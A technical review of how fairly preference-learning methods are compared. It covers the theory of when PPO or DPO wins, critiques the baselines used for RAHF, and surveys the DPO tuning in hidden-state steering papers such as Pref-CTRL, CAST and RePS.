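The prompts used for PPO need the same check. On Llama 3 8B, Ivison and colleagues got 64.1 with DPO and 65.8 with PPO and the 70B reward model. When they replaced some of PPO's prompts with mathematics and coding prompts, its score fell to 58.9, below the SFT model's 61.3. Had they tried only that prompt mix, they would have concluded that DPO was better by about 5 points. The same change lowered the older 13B model's score by only 0.4 points, so the Llama run may have failed.

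### When DPO or RLHF should win in theory

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) compare DPO with RLHF, scoring both by the RLHF objective with the true reward. They show that even with unlimited data and perfect training, one method can be better than the other, depending on what the two networks can represent.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
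|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the ideal policy** | Tie | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy can't** | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

The tie between RLHF and DPO is the equivalence shown in DPO's derivation. When only the reward model falls short, it loses some of the information in the preference pairs, and RLHF then trains the policy on a distorted reward. DPO avoids this step by training the policy directly on the pairs.

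RLHF has the advantage when the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy model cannot represent the ideal policy. Maximising RLHF's objective minimises the KL divergence from the ideal policy, as in DPO's derivation, so RLHF finds the best policy available. DPO instead finds the policy that best predicts preferences between responses sampled from the reference model. It may fit common reference responses well at the expense of responses that the trained policy will produce. Shi and colleagues give an example in which DPO still performs worse than RLHF when it trains on fresh samples.

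They also argue that the policy has the harder job. A reward model needs only one score for a finished response, but the ideal policy must account for future reward at every token. Before the last token, its adjustment to the reference model depends on

$$q^*(y_t \mid s_t) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y_{t+1} \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{q^*(y_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1})/\beta}\big],$$

and at the last token $q^*$ equals the reward. If the reward is 1 for a correct final answer, the reward model only has to check that answer. The policy must also learn, at each earlier step, which continuations are likely to lead to it.

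Because of this difference, DPO can need more data. Shi and colleagues analyse a task with two-token responses in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward for the first token. With $n$ preference pairs, a reward model can reach a squared error of order $k \log d / n$, while DPO's error can't fall faster than $d/n$. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000 and a million pairs, these bounds are about 0.00007 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

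The theorem doesn't prove that RLHF beats DPO when RLHF uses a method that computers can run efficiently. RLHF's smaller error requires a search for the best small set of features, which quickly becomes impractical. For an efficient method, the paper guarantees only an error of order $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$, or about 0.008 in this example, which is worse than DPO's 0.001. The result for DPO applies only when $n$ is at least about $d^2$, and throughout that range the efficient method's guarantee is no better than $d/n$. The efficient method may do better in practice than its guarantee.

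Small experiments by Shi and colleagues support the general picture. They trained 774-million-parameter GPT-2 models, freezing some layers to weaken either the reward model or the policy. RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was weak, and lost when only the reward model was weak. With 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, an explicit reward model also learned preferences better than DPO did, especially when data were scarce. However, the "strong" reward model was the same model that supplied the true reward, an advantage that ordinary PPO baselines don't have.

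The theory is harder to use to explain published results, because nobody knows whether a real network can represent the true reward. Shi and colleagues attribute DPO's win over PPO in the first DPO paper to a weak reward model. But in that paper's sentiment experiment, Rafailov and colleagues also ran PPO with the true reward, and DPO still did better. A weak reward model can't explain that result, but poor PPO tuning could.

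### What "the same data" can mean

Ivison and colleagues say they used exactly the same data for DPO and PPO, but add in a footnote that PPO also generated new responses during training. On UltraFeedback, PPO sampled one new response for each of 60,908 prompts, so it arguably had more data.

PPO's reward model learned from the same preference pairs as DPO, so its scores for the new responses PPO generated during training added no human or GPT-4 judgements. Those responses still helped PPO by letting it correct mistakes that the current policy was making. PPO also needed more computation. Its UltraFeedback run took three days, plus about 10 hours for the reward model, compared with nine hours for DPO.

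DPO can use fresh responses too. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) points out that DPO's loss doesn't depend on how the samples were generated. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a less demanding option, which is to generate a batch of pairs with the current model before training and optionally mix them with existing data. In the HH-RLHF experiment by Xu and colleagues, iterated DPO closed about 60% of the reward gap between ordinary DPO and PPO. A comparison between PPO and ordinary offline DPO therefore combines the effect of the algorithm with the effect of fresh responses. To isolate the algorithm's effect, researchers should give DPO the same reward model and as many new responses as PPO.

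The objection is stronger when the new responses come with outside feedback, such as the results of running code or scores from a reward model trained on other people's labels. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) covers a simpler case, where a method learns from fixed preference pairs and then collects numerical rewards. The paper says it is unfair to compare this method with purely offline DPO, and adds an online phase to DPO.

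A large reward model is a borderline case. Ivison and colleagues' 70B model was trained on the same pairs as DPO, but it also contained knowledge from a much larger pre-trained model. Their best PPO policy beat DPO by 1.8 points on UltraFeedback, but by only 1.2 when the reward model was the same size as the policy. They could also have used the 70B model to label new pairs for DPO.

Two preference datasets with the same number of labels can also differ in how informative they are. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) proposes generating many responses and using a fixed labelling budget on the most informative pairs. In the Bradley-Terry model, if one response wins with probability $p$, a label carries information $p(1-p)$ about the reward gap, which is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.05 when one side wins 95% of the time. The best choice of pairs also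 depends on how each comparison would affect the final policy. With the same number of labels, the paper's selection methods produced better DPO models than common alternatives did. If a new method includes its own way of choosing pairs, its DPO baseline should train on the same pairs. Otherwise, the comparison can't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the pair selection.

The conditions researchers need to match depend on their claim. To claim that one complete training recipe makes better use of a set of labels than another, they need to give both recipes the same labels and outside feedback, and report how much computation each used. The 13B comparison by Ivison and colleagues comes close to this standard. To claim that PPO's update is better than DPO's, researchers also need to match the reward model and the supply of fresh responses, which Ivison and colleagues didn't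 do in that comparison.

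## RAHF, a hidden-state method, and the baselines it was compared with

Hidden-state methods can learn from the same preference pairs as DPO and PPO, but they often do so in several stages, which makes it harder to check whether the baselines were treated equally. RAHF (representation alignment from human feedback) is a useful case because its developers list most of their settings. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Preferences through Representation Engineering* that RAHF beat other methods that don't use reinforcement learning and was comparable to PPO. In a 2024 revision with different data, RAHF beat both DPO and PPO on most tests. The models are several generations old, so the comparison is of interest for how well it supports the claim.

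### How RAHF works

RAHF extends LoRRA (low-rank representation adaptation), which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, introduced as a way to control traits such as honesty. They take an ordinary question with its answer, add either "Give a truthful answer" or "Give an untruthful answer", and run a frozen chat model on both versions. The answer is the same each time, so any difference in the activations comes from the added prompt. For each token of the answer, the difference at layer $k$ is

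$$v^{(k)} = h^{(k)}(x^+) - h^{(k)}(x^-).$$

A LoRA adapter then learns to produce this shift without either prompt by minimising the distance between its activations and the original activations plus $\alpha v^{(k)}$.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, LoRRA raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model from 31.0% to 42.3%. Adding the differences directly to the activations at test time raised it to 47.9%, but took more than three times as much computation per answer.

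LoRRA relies on the model already being able to distinguish the meanings of the two prompts. Liu and colleagues argue that a model without preference training must first be trained to make this distinction, so they added a training stage, which has two versions, before the subtraction.

The single-model version, SCIT, uses two long instructions, one asking for a good, respectful and honest assistant and the other for a bad, disrespectful and dishonest one. Chosen responses go with the first instruction and rejected responses with the second. If $p$ is the instruction that matches response $r$ to query $q$, and $p^*$ is the opposite one, training maximises

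$$\log \frac{\pi(r \mid p, q)}{\pi(r \mid p, q) + \pi(r \mid p^*, q)}.$$

By Bayes' rule, this fraction is the probability that the response came from the matching instruction, if both instructions are equally common. A response three times as probable under the matching instruction gives 75%. DPO compares two responses to the same prompt, whereas SCIT compares two prompts for the same response. Liu and colleagues write the formula with $e$ raised to each probability, but they presumably mean log-probabilities, which give the formula above. The probability of a whole response is so small that both exponentials would otherwise be about 1 whatever the model learned. A KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point.

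The two-model version, Dual, is simpler. It uses SFT to train two copies of the model, a "good" one on the chosen responses and a "bad" one on the rejected responses.

The next stage subtracts activations, as in LoRRA. SCIT runs the same response through one model under both instructions. Dual runs it through the good model under the good instruction and through the bad model under the bad one. Subtracting the activations of a rejected response from those of a chosen one wouldn't work, because their tokens don't line up position by position.

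Finally, a LoRA adapter on the original base model learns to match the base activations plus α times the difference, using the same loss as LoRRA. For the main results, α was 5 and the loss covered every second layer between layers 10 and 20 of a 32-layer model. The models trained in the first stage are used only to supply the targets, not to generate text.

### The reported win

In the 2024 revision, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF to make a base model, then used UltraFeedback for preference training. HIR (hindsight instruction relabelling) is the earlier method that inspired SCIT. The AlpacaEval scores are from version 1. The table gives the average score on six tests with fixed answers, including GSM8K and TruthfulQA. ToxiGen measures accuracy at identifying harmful statements.

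| Method | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | Six fixed-answer tests | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on chosen responses | 73.48 | 4.772 | 55.9 | 49.9 |
| HIR | 61.81 | 4.541 | 55.4 | 43.1 |
| PPO | 44.69 | 4.784 | 56.2 | 48.6 |
| DPO | 83.68 | 5.678 | 56.5 | 59.3 |
| RAHF, Dual | 86.98 | 5.736 | 56.6 | 50.9 |
| RAHF, SCIT | 87.44 | 5.506 | 57.3 | 67.5 |

SCIT leads DPO by 3.8 points on AlpacaEval. With 805 prompts, the standard error of a win rate $w$ is $\sqrt{w(1-w)/805}$, or about 1.2 points for SCIT and 1.3 for DPO. AlpacaEval's documentation lists similar errors, such as 1.1 for a model at 88.4% and 1.2 for one at 86.1%. If the two errors are independent, SCIT's lead has a standard error of about 1.75 points and a 95% interval from 0.3 to 7.2. The interval for Dual's 3.3-point lead runs from slightly below zero to 6.8. Both models answered the same prompts, so a paired comparison would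 probably narrow these intervals. The intervals account only for the choice of prompts. Liu and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so randomness in training adds uncertainty that the intervals don't include.

The MT-Bench results don't show that RAHF generally beats DPO. SCIT scored lower than DPO on both the first and second turns. Dual led DPO by 0.06 points overall, equivalent to about nine of the 160 answers scoring one point higher.

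The best evidence for SCIT is a human evaluation in which six volunteers compared 100 dialogues each. Against DPO, SCIT had 41 wins, 21 losses and 38 ties. If these are counts out of 100, two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven less than 2% of the time. The corresponding result for Dual, 35 wins to 22, could easily be chance. Liu and colleagues don't explain how they assigned the six comparisons to the six volunteers, so each comparison may reflect one person's taste.

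They also repeated part of the experiment with Mistral 7B, without SCIT:

| Method | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench, overall | MT-Bench, first turn | MT-Bench, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on chosen responses | 87.24 | 5.14 | 5.44 | 4.83 |
| DPO | 91.63 | 5.18 | 5.54 | 4.81 |
| RAHF, Dual | 94.19 | 6.06 | 6.04 | 6.08 |

Dual leads by 2.6 points on AlpacaEval, about two standard errors. Its lead on MT-Bench is 0.88 points, far larger than with Llama, and most of it comes from the second turn.

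### A PPO run with a different starting point

PPO finished 29 points below SFT on AlpacaEval, but it didn't start from that SFT model, so the gap alone isn't a sign of a failed run. PPO started from the base model, which had been trained to answer using HH-RLHF. The SFT baseline was then further trained on the chosen responses in UltraFeedback, and Liu and colleagues used a model trained the same way as the reference for DPO. PPO's policy was never trained directly on those responses, which influenced it only through the reward model.

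The revision gives no AlpacaEval score for the base model, so PPO may have improved it a lot or made it worse. A low score can come from a successful PPO run that started from a weak model. For example, on AlpacaEval's version 1 leaderboard, a PPO model from the AlpacaFarm project scores 41.2%, while Alpaca 7B, an SFT model, scores 26.5%.

The other tests suggest that PPO produced a weak chat model rather than a broken one. It matched SFT on MT-Bench and had the highest GSM8K accuracy of all the methods (17.5%). On TruthfulQA it scored 48.2%, against 42.7% for the base model. But in 100 comparisons, people preferred SCIT's answers 88 times and PPO's once, with 11 ties.

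Short answers may account for some of this. When Liu and colleagues asked for an executive summary of a company, the PPO model's answer was two sentences long, while DPO's had six numbered sections and SCIT's had eight. That is only one example, and they don't report average lengths. But the AlpacaEval documentation shows that when the lengths clearly differ, its GPT-4 judge prefers the longer answer 68% of the time, compared with 64% for people. Version 1 of AlpacaEval does not correct for length. The same bias could have contributed to RAHF's lead over DPO.

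The PPO settings would tend to keep the policy close to its starting point. Liu and colleagues used DeepSpeed-Chat, a Microsoft training framework, with "adaptive modifications" to its settings that they don't explain. The learning rate was $5 \times 10^{-7}$, half of what Ivison and colleagues used, and the KL weight was 0.2, four times theirs. The KL comparison is only suggestive, because the effect of a KL weight depends on the scale of the rewards. Batches held 64 responses, the size that worked badly for Xu and colleagues on code. The paper lists one value for each setting and doesn't report a search.

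The 2023 version gives another reason to distrust the PPO result. Its experiments started from Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on Alpaca's instruction data and used preferences from HH-RLHF. Liu and colleagues wrote then that methods without a reward model lagged behind reinforcement learning, while RAHF performed comparably to reinforcement learning. In the revision, PPO came last on AlpacaEval and in the human comparisons. The tests also changed, and the earlier ones included a reward model's score, which PPO is designed to raise. Still, a change this large suggests that PPO's rank depended mostly on the set-up.

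The comparison therefore shows only that RAHF produced a better assistant than one PPO run that had a different starting point and no reported tuning. This is almost no evidence about whether RAHF is a better method than PPO.

### One DPO configuration

DPO is a stronger baseline. It beat SFT by 10 points on AlpacaEval and by 0.9 on MT-Bench, so the run clearly worked. It is unclear whether DPO was near its peak score, because the appendix lists only one configuration, which used LoRA with rank 16, a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$, a β of 0.1, a batch size of 128 and three epochs.

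β is the setting most worth questioning. Its value of 0.1 matches the default from the first DPO paper and is at least ten times the best values found in the wider searches described earlier. Those searches used other models and usually trained all the weights, so they don't prove that 0.1 was wrong here, but they were good reason to test smaller values.

The learning rate is harder to judge. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, recalls that after DPO appeared in May 2023, researchers took a while to find suitable data and settings, including "surprisingly low learning rates". A rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ would be high for training all the weights, but LoRA usually works with higher rates. This one could therefore have been too high, too low or about right, and a search over a few learning rates and values of β would have shown which.

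On Mistral, DPO improved much less over SFT, by 4.4 points on AlpacaEval and 0.04 on MT-Bench. Liu and colleagues say they continued with the previous experimental set-up and list no separate settings for this model. If they kept the Llama settings, DPO may have suited Mistral less well, which would explain part of Dual's large lead on MT-Bench. However, RAHF apparently kept its Llama settings too, so the result is evidence that its configuration transfers better than DPO's to a new model without further tuning.

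DPO also appears to have trained on less data. Liu and colleagues split their UltraFeedback training set into three parts:

| Part | RAHF | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Teaching the preference to one or two models | Training the reward model | All preference training |
| Second | Training the final adapter | Running PPO | Not used |

The RAHF paper assigns the first part to "the training of other baselines", which would include DPO, SFT and HIR. It doesn't explain the purpose of the third part.

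The paper doesn't give the size of each part, but the number of updates and the batch size limit how much text the second part could have added for RAHF. SCIT's final stage took 500 updates with 16 examples each, so it used at most 8,000. Dual's took 2,500 updates with 8 examples each, so it used at most 20,000. This stage pairs each response with two instructions, and the difference $v$ doesn't depend on which response the annotator preferred. RAHF may therefore have had more prompts and responses than DPO but no more preference labels.

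That makes the imbalance less serious than it first looks, but still a problem. DPO could also have trained on the second part, with its labels, and the new prompts might have helped it more than a third pass over the first part did. The published results don't show how much of the 3.8 points this would have recovered.

### RAHF's own sensitivity

An appendix reports what happened when Liu and colleagues changed α or the layers. These are the AlpacaEval scores, and DPO's was 83.68.

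| α | Layers | SCIT | Dual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10–20 | 70.28 | 73.74 |
| 5 | 10–20 | 87.44 | 86.98 |
| 10 | 10–20 | 67.50 | 70.67 |
| 5 | 2–12 | 62.40 | 58.32 |
| 5 | 20–30 | 76.25 | 26.93 |

Only the configuration in the main results beats DPO. With α at 1 or 10, SCIT would have scored 13 or 16 points below DPO, and also below plain SFT. Dual fell to 26.93 when it used the upper layers. Liu and colleagues attribute this drop to larger activation differences near the top of the network, which make the same α disturb the model more, and to the mismatch between two separately trained models.

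When converted from win rates to Elo ratings, SCIT's lead over DPO is about 53 points, while the difference between SCIT's own best and worst α is about 210. The lead is also small compared with the 295-point spread that Mahadik and colleagues found for DPO, although that comparison is rough because their ratings came from different judges and opponents.

To match SCIT, DPO would need to increase its gain over SFT from 10.2 points to 14.0, or by about 37%. An increase that large is plausible, since DPO's gain over SFT grew by 38% between the first SimPO study and the wider search by Gorbatovski and colleagues. Tuning may not account for all of that growth, however.

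The table shows that RAHF is sensitive to its settings. It doesn't show that Liu and colleagues tried several settings for RAHF, kept the best and gave DPO only one chance. They say they followed the settings in *Representation Engineering*, and for SCIT the two papers mostly agree:

| Setting for the adapter | LoRRA, 7B model | SCIT | Dual |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Layers | 10–20 | 10–20 | 10–20 |
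| LoRA rank | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Learning rate | $3 \times 10^{-4}$ | $3 \times 10^{-4}$ | $9 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Batch size | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Updates | 40 to 80 | 500 | 2,500 |

Zou and colleagues had chosen these layers because later ones were unstable in the 7-billion-parameter model. They were working on honesty in a chat model, so their settings might not have suited general preferences in another model. The copied α of 5 was the best of the three values that Liu and colleagues tried on AlpacaEval.

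The number of updates for SCIT did change, and several of Dual's settings have no counterpart in the earlier paper. Dual also uses only the first 64 tokens of each response. Liu and colleagues explain that the instruction has less influence on later tokens, "leading to a decrease in performance", which implies that they tried longer stretches. They don't name the test behind this choice or report how many other values they tried. They probably did some tuning of Dual, and they may also have run DPO trials that they left out of the appendix.

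SCIT's best α also depends on the test. On the six fixed-answer tests, its average was 55.8 at α = 1, 57.3 at 5 and 57.7 at 10. Tuning on those tests would have selected α = 10, which gives SCIT a score of 67.50 on AlpacaEval. So α doesn't appear to have been tuned on the fixed-answer tests, but the results can't rule out that it was tuned on AlpacaEval.

### The evidence in RAHF's favour

Even if DPO was under-tuned, a tuned DPO might not have beaten RAHF, which may not have been at its peak either. Liu and colleagues report only three values of α, with large drops on both sides of 5, so a value such as 4 or 7 could have scored higher. If they did take α and the layers from earlier work without a search, then both methods used inherited settings, and RAHF performed better under those conditions.

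Some of the evidence for RAHF doesn't involve DPO. Dual's good model is trained the same way as the SFT baseline, so the 13.5-point difference between that baseline and the finished Dual model measures fairly directly what the bad model, the subtraction and the adapter add to imitation. Almost all of this gain depends on pushing the activations several times further than the measured difference, since it shrinks to 0.3 points at α = 1.

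Liu and colleagues also tested whether the teaching stage matters. Plain LoRRA, which learns nothing from the preference data, scored 4.407 on MT-Bench. A version that learned only from the chosen responses scored 5.219, compared with 5.506 for SCIT and 5.736 for Dual. MT-Bench is too noisy for the smaller gaps to mean much, but the order is what we'd expect if learning from both responses in each pair helps. Under-tuning of DPO can't explain these differences. The results support the claim that RAHF extracts something useful from rejected responses, as DPO also does.

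Liu and colleagues published their code and asked a colleague who didn't know the method to install and run it, which produced nearly identical results. This makes a mistake in RAHF's own scores less likely, but it doesn't test whether the baselines had good settings. A literature search found no published rerun of RAHF against a tuned DPO or PPO, so its lead over DPO has been neither proven nor refuted.

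## How other hidden-state methods tune their DPO baselines

RAHF beat DPO in a comparison that used only one DPO configuration. Newer papers on hidden-state methods rarely tune DPO any better, and some don't train it at all. Most of these papers claim less than RAHF's developers did, so a weak baseline weakens their conclusions less.

Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), in *Pref-CTRL*, build on an earlier method, RE-Control, which leaves the language model's weights alone. RE-Control trains a small network $V$ to predict, from the last layer's hidden state $s$, the score a reward model will give the finished response. During generation it repeatedly adjusts an edit $u$ to that state so that the predicted score rises:

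$$u \leftarrow u + \alpha\, \nabla V(s + u).$$

Pref-CTRL adds two terms to the training loss for $V$. The first is the Bradley-Terry loss, $-\log \sigma(V(s_w) - V(s_l))$, where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the final states of the chosen and rejected responses. The second is a penalty that keeps the value of the model's own response close to that of the chosen one.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, switch off a model's attention heads one at a time to see which raise or lower its preference for the wanted answer. Their method, CAST, then learns a small change to the output of four to eight heads. The loss has the same form as DPO's, with the unedited model as the reference. The main difference is that training can change only 256 to 16,384 numbers instead of billions of weights.

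*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) covers a narrower task, training a model to work a given concept, such as apple trees, into its answers. Its loss, RePS, is based on SimPO's and favours the response with the concept when a steering vector is added, and the response without it when the vector's direction is removed.

*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, 2025) compares prompting, SFT, DPO and added vectors as ways to make a model express an emotion or a personality trait, but proposes no new training method.

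| Study | Base models | How DPO ran | Search for the hidden-state method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pref-CTRL | Vicuna 7B, Hermes 3 8B | LoRA, rank 8; β 0.1; learning rate $5 \times 10^{-6}$; 10,000 updates; no search reported | Step size α and number of steps, from validation runs |
| CAST | Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B, GPT-2 Large, GPT-J 6B, LION Llama 3 8B | Released DPO models, not retrained on CAST's pairs | Heads and strength, on data outside the test |
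| RePS | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B | Not run; the closest baseline is BiPO, a DPO-style loss for vectors, with β 0.1 | 72 or 168 runs, then a strength for each concept |
| Emotion steering | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 4B | LoRA, rank 32; β 0.1; learning rate $10^{-4}$, with $5 \times 10^{-4}$ also tried; 32 to 4,096 updates | Dataset, way of building the vector, layers, strength |

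Wherever these researchers set β themselves, they chose 0.1, far above the best values in the wider DPO searches. Their learning rates differ by a factor of 20, although both DPO set-ups use LoRA on models of about the same size. Both rates could be reasonable because the data and run lengths also differ, but neither paper reports a search to support its choice. Banayeeanzade and colleagues swept the learning rate for SFT, then reused the LoRA set-up for DPO.

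### Pref-CTRL against an untuned DPO

DPO wins most of the comparisons in *Pref-CTRL*, even without tuning. Each cell in the table gives DPO's win rate and then Pref-CTRL's, in percent, against the response that people preferred in the dataset, on 1,000 prompts. SHP is a collection of Reddit answers.

| Data and model | Llama 3.3 as judge | DeepSeek R1 (distilled) as judge | GPT-5.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
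| SHP, Vicuna | 71.8, 73.5 | 70.7, 70.0 | 56.3, 53.7 |
| SHP, Hermes | 83.5, 80.4 | 79.1, 76.4 | 65.8, 61.4 |
| HH-RLHF, Vicuna | 85.1, 82.9 | 89.0, 85.6 | 81.2, 74.6 |
| HH-RLHF, Hermes | 86.8, 85.7 | 78.7, 84.3 | 75.8, 73.6 |

DPO is ahead in 10 of the 12 cells, and its average lead across all 12 is 1.8 points. If we treat the two win rates in each cell as independent, each gap has a standard error of about 1.5 to 2.2 points. Four gaps exceed two standard errors, and three of those favour DPO. In the fourth, Pref-CTRL leads by 5.6 points on HH-RLHF with Hermes, but only under the DeepSeek judge.

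Ashrafi and colleagues conclude that Pref-CTRL matches DPO, which is a little generous to Pref-CTRL. DPO may have had room to improve, since with 16 pairs per update on a single GPU, 10,000 updates cover HH-RLHF about once and less than half of SHP. Pref-CTRL's value network also learned from the scores of UltraRM, a separate reward model that DPO didn't use. This should have helped it on the average UltraRM score, but Pref-CTRL led only on HH-RLHF, and DPO led on SHP.

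The paper's main claim is that Pref-CTRL beats RE-Control. It does in all 12 cells, but the median lead is only 0.55 points. Ashrafi and colleagues mark some leads of 0.2 points as statistically significant, which is hard to accept when 0.2 points is two prompts in a thousand. They also ran both methods with the same α and number of steps, which may not suit both equally well because α multiplies the gradient of $V$ and the new loss terms can change how steep $V$ is. They swept these settings only for Pref-CTRL, so RE-Control may be the under-tuned method in this paper.

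### Prompting beats DPO and vectors on emotions

A few example sentences in the prompt worked better than any trained method in the emotion study. The table gives the best representative run of each kind on Llama 3.1 8B. The open-answer column shows the share of free-text responses in which GPT-4o recognised the target emotion. In the multiple-choice test, the model picks its current emotion from a list.

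| Method | Training or example data | Open answers | Multiple choice | Fluency (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples | EmoVignette | 87.3% | 100.0% | 4.6 |
| Vector added at layers 16 and 17 | GoEmotions | 74.5% | 98.6% | 4.3 |
| SFT | EmoTranslate | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.8 |
| DPO | CARER | 57.8% | 34.0% | 4.5 |

I would trust the first two rows much more than the last. The vectors had a wide hyperparameter search, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain why they scored 13 points below prompting. DPO had no search over β, and its results look as if the training steps were too large. On Gemma 3 4B, the share of open answers with the right emotion rose from 44% after 128 updates to 61% after 2,048, then fell to 38% after 4,096. Fluency dropped from 4.2 to 2.2 over the same range. At the higher learning rate on Llama, fluency was 1.3.

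Banayeeanzade and colleagues varied the number of updates to control how strongly DPO steered the model. Most papers don't make DPO's strength adjustable, but doing so doesn't replace a hyperparameter search. Stopping a run early limits how far the model moves, while a lower learning rate lets it train on more of the data before it has moved that far.

The data also differ from row to row. DPO needs paired responses, which ruled out some datasets. DPO's result in the table comes from CARER. On that dataset, DPO scored 49% on open answers and SFT scored 34% at the same learning rate, though SFT ran for four times as many updates. SFT's lead in the table may therefore come more from the EmoTranslate data than from the training method.

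### RePS and a baseline with one setting fixed

Wu and colleagues came closest to equal search effort. On the Gemma 2 models, they gave each loss 72 runs over the same grid of layers, batch sizes, learning rates, training lengths and dropout rates. On Gemma 3, they gave RePS and ordinary imitation training 168 runs each and left out BiPO because it had done badly on the smaller models. They tuned on three concepts selected with the help of vectors trained by RePS, which may have given their own method a slight advantage in the search.

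The score runs from 0 to 2 and combines three judgements: whether the concept appears, whether the answer follows the instruction, and whether it is fluent. These are the results for single steering vectors:

| Model | Prompt | RePS | Imitation | BiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.756 | 0.663 | 0.199 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.892 | 0.788 | 0.217 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.486 | 1.230 | 1.219 | not run |
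| Gemma 3 27B | 1.547 | 1.269 | 1.228 | not run |

Prompting outperforms Wu and colleagues' method on the three larger models, even though they tuned the method through a long search. They acknowledge the result and claim only to have narrowed the gap with prompting.

BiPO's very low scores are harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues suspect its tie to the reference model, because the original model finds a steered response very unlikely, for instance a programming answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. The strength of that tie is β, which they left at 0.1 and out of the grid. BiPO's loss is $-\log \sigma(\alpha\beta m)$, where $m$ is the same gap between log-ratios as in DPO and α is a random strength between −1 and 1. With α at 0.5, the weight on a pair falls to 0.1 when

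$$m = \frac{\ln 9}{0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 44 \text{ nats}.$$

Suppose the steered response is 100 nats less probable than the plain one under the original model. After a gain of 44 nats, it is still 56 nats less probable, and training has already slowed. At β = 0.01, the weight wouldn't fall that far until the gain reached 440 nats. A smaller β might therefore have fixed the problem, so their explanation may be right and still not count against BiPO. BiPO did much better in experiments by Zhang, Guo and colleagues, where it scored 84.9% on question answering with Qwen2 7B, compared with 79.3% for a released DPO model. That is a different task, but BiPO can evidently learn a useful vector.

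RePS is itself closer to imitation than to DPO. When the vector is added, its loss compares

$$\beta^{+}\,\bar\ell_{\text{steered}} - \bar\ell_{\text{plain}},$$

where $\bar\ell$ is a response's average log-probability per token and $\beta^{+}$ is the number of nats by which the original model prefers the plain response, or 1 if that is larger. In the example, $\beta^{+}$ is 100. If both averages are −1, the comparison comes to −99 and the weight on the pair is almost exactly 1. It stays there until the model predicts the steered response nearly perfectly. The steered response's term also counts 100 times as much as the plain one's. This probably explains why RePS and imitation training score within 0.05 of each other on the Gemma 3 models. Repeated runs with new seeds differed by up to 0.05 as well, so only the larger gains on Gemma 2 are good evidence for RePS.

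### Choosing the strength and the layer

Added vectors, like RAHF, can be very sensitive to the choice of layer and strength. In the emotion study, vectors worked on open answers at many layers between 8 and 17, but only those at layers 16 and 17 also passed the multiple-choice test. The best strengths were 3 to 9 on Llama 3.1 70B, 20 to 40 on Qwen3 4B and 1,000 to 1,800 on Gemma 3 4B. Even at the right layers, leaving out one instruction when building the vector cut the multiple-choice score from 98.6% to 5.7%.

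A researcher therefore has to search for these settings, and the easiest way to choose them is by the score that the paper will report. Banayeeanzade and colleagues report the best runs from sweeps scored on their own evaluation tasks, so some of the vectors' success comes from selecting those runs. The other papers don't tune on their test results. Wu and colleagues use five instructions to choose a strength for each concept and report the score on five others. Zhang, Guo and colleagues choose heads and strengths without using test results.

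Tuning on separate data keeps lucky test scores from deciding the settings, but the hidden-state method may still be the only one tuned for the metric. CAST's results on ConFiQA, which tests whether a model follows the supplied text when it contradicts what the model learned in training, are an example. The researchers chose CAST's strength using a score that rewards short, exact answers and penalises length, whereas nobody chose the released DPO model for brevity.

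The table gives CAST's score minus DPO's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals where the paper reports them. One version of CAST edits the hidden states at every token, and the other edits them only while the model processes the prompt. TL;DR is a summarisation task, scored by win rate against human summaries.

| Test | Every token | Prompt only |
|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA, Llama 3: output contains the answer | −7.0 (−8.7 to −5.3) | −6.4 |
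| ConFiQA, Llama 3: output is exactly the answer | −44.0 (−46.2 to −41.9) | +20.7 (18.5 to 22.8) |
| ConFiQA, Qwen2: output contains the answer | +3.7 (2.1 to 5.3) | −12.6 |
| ConFiQA, Qwen2: output is exactly the answer | +12.5 (10.8 to 14.0) | +21.1 |
| TL;DR, GPT-J | −0.4 (−3.9 to 3.1) | −9.3 |
| TL;DR, LION Llama 3 | −5.6 (−8.3 to −2.9) | −1.9 (−4.7 to 1.1) |

On Llama 3, the prompt-only version gives the exact answer far more often than DPO, but its outputs contain the right answer less often overall. Much of its 20.7-point lead in exact matches therefore probably comes from format. An output such as "Jane Conrad, a social worker and activist" contains the answer but isn't an exact match.

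Zhang, Guo and colleagues describe CAST as competitive with DPO, but on summaries each version is competitive on only one of the two models. Editing every token nearly ties with DPO on GPT-J but loses by 5.6 points on LION. Editing only the prompt nearly ties on LION but loses clearly on GPT-J. The intervals also leave out variation between training runs.

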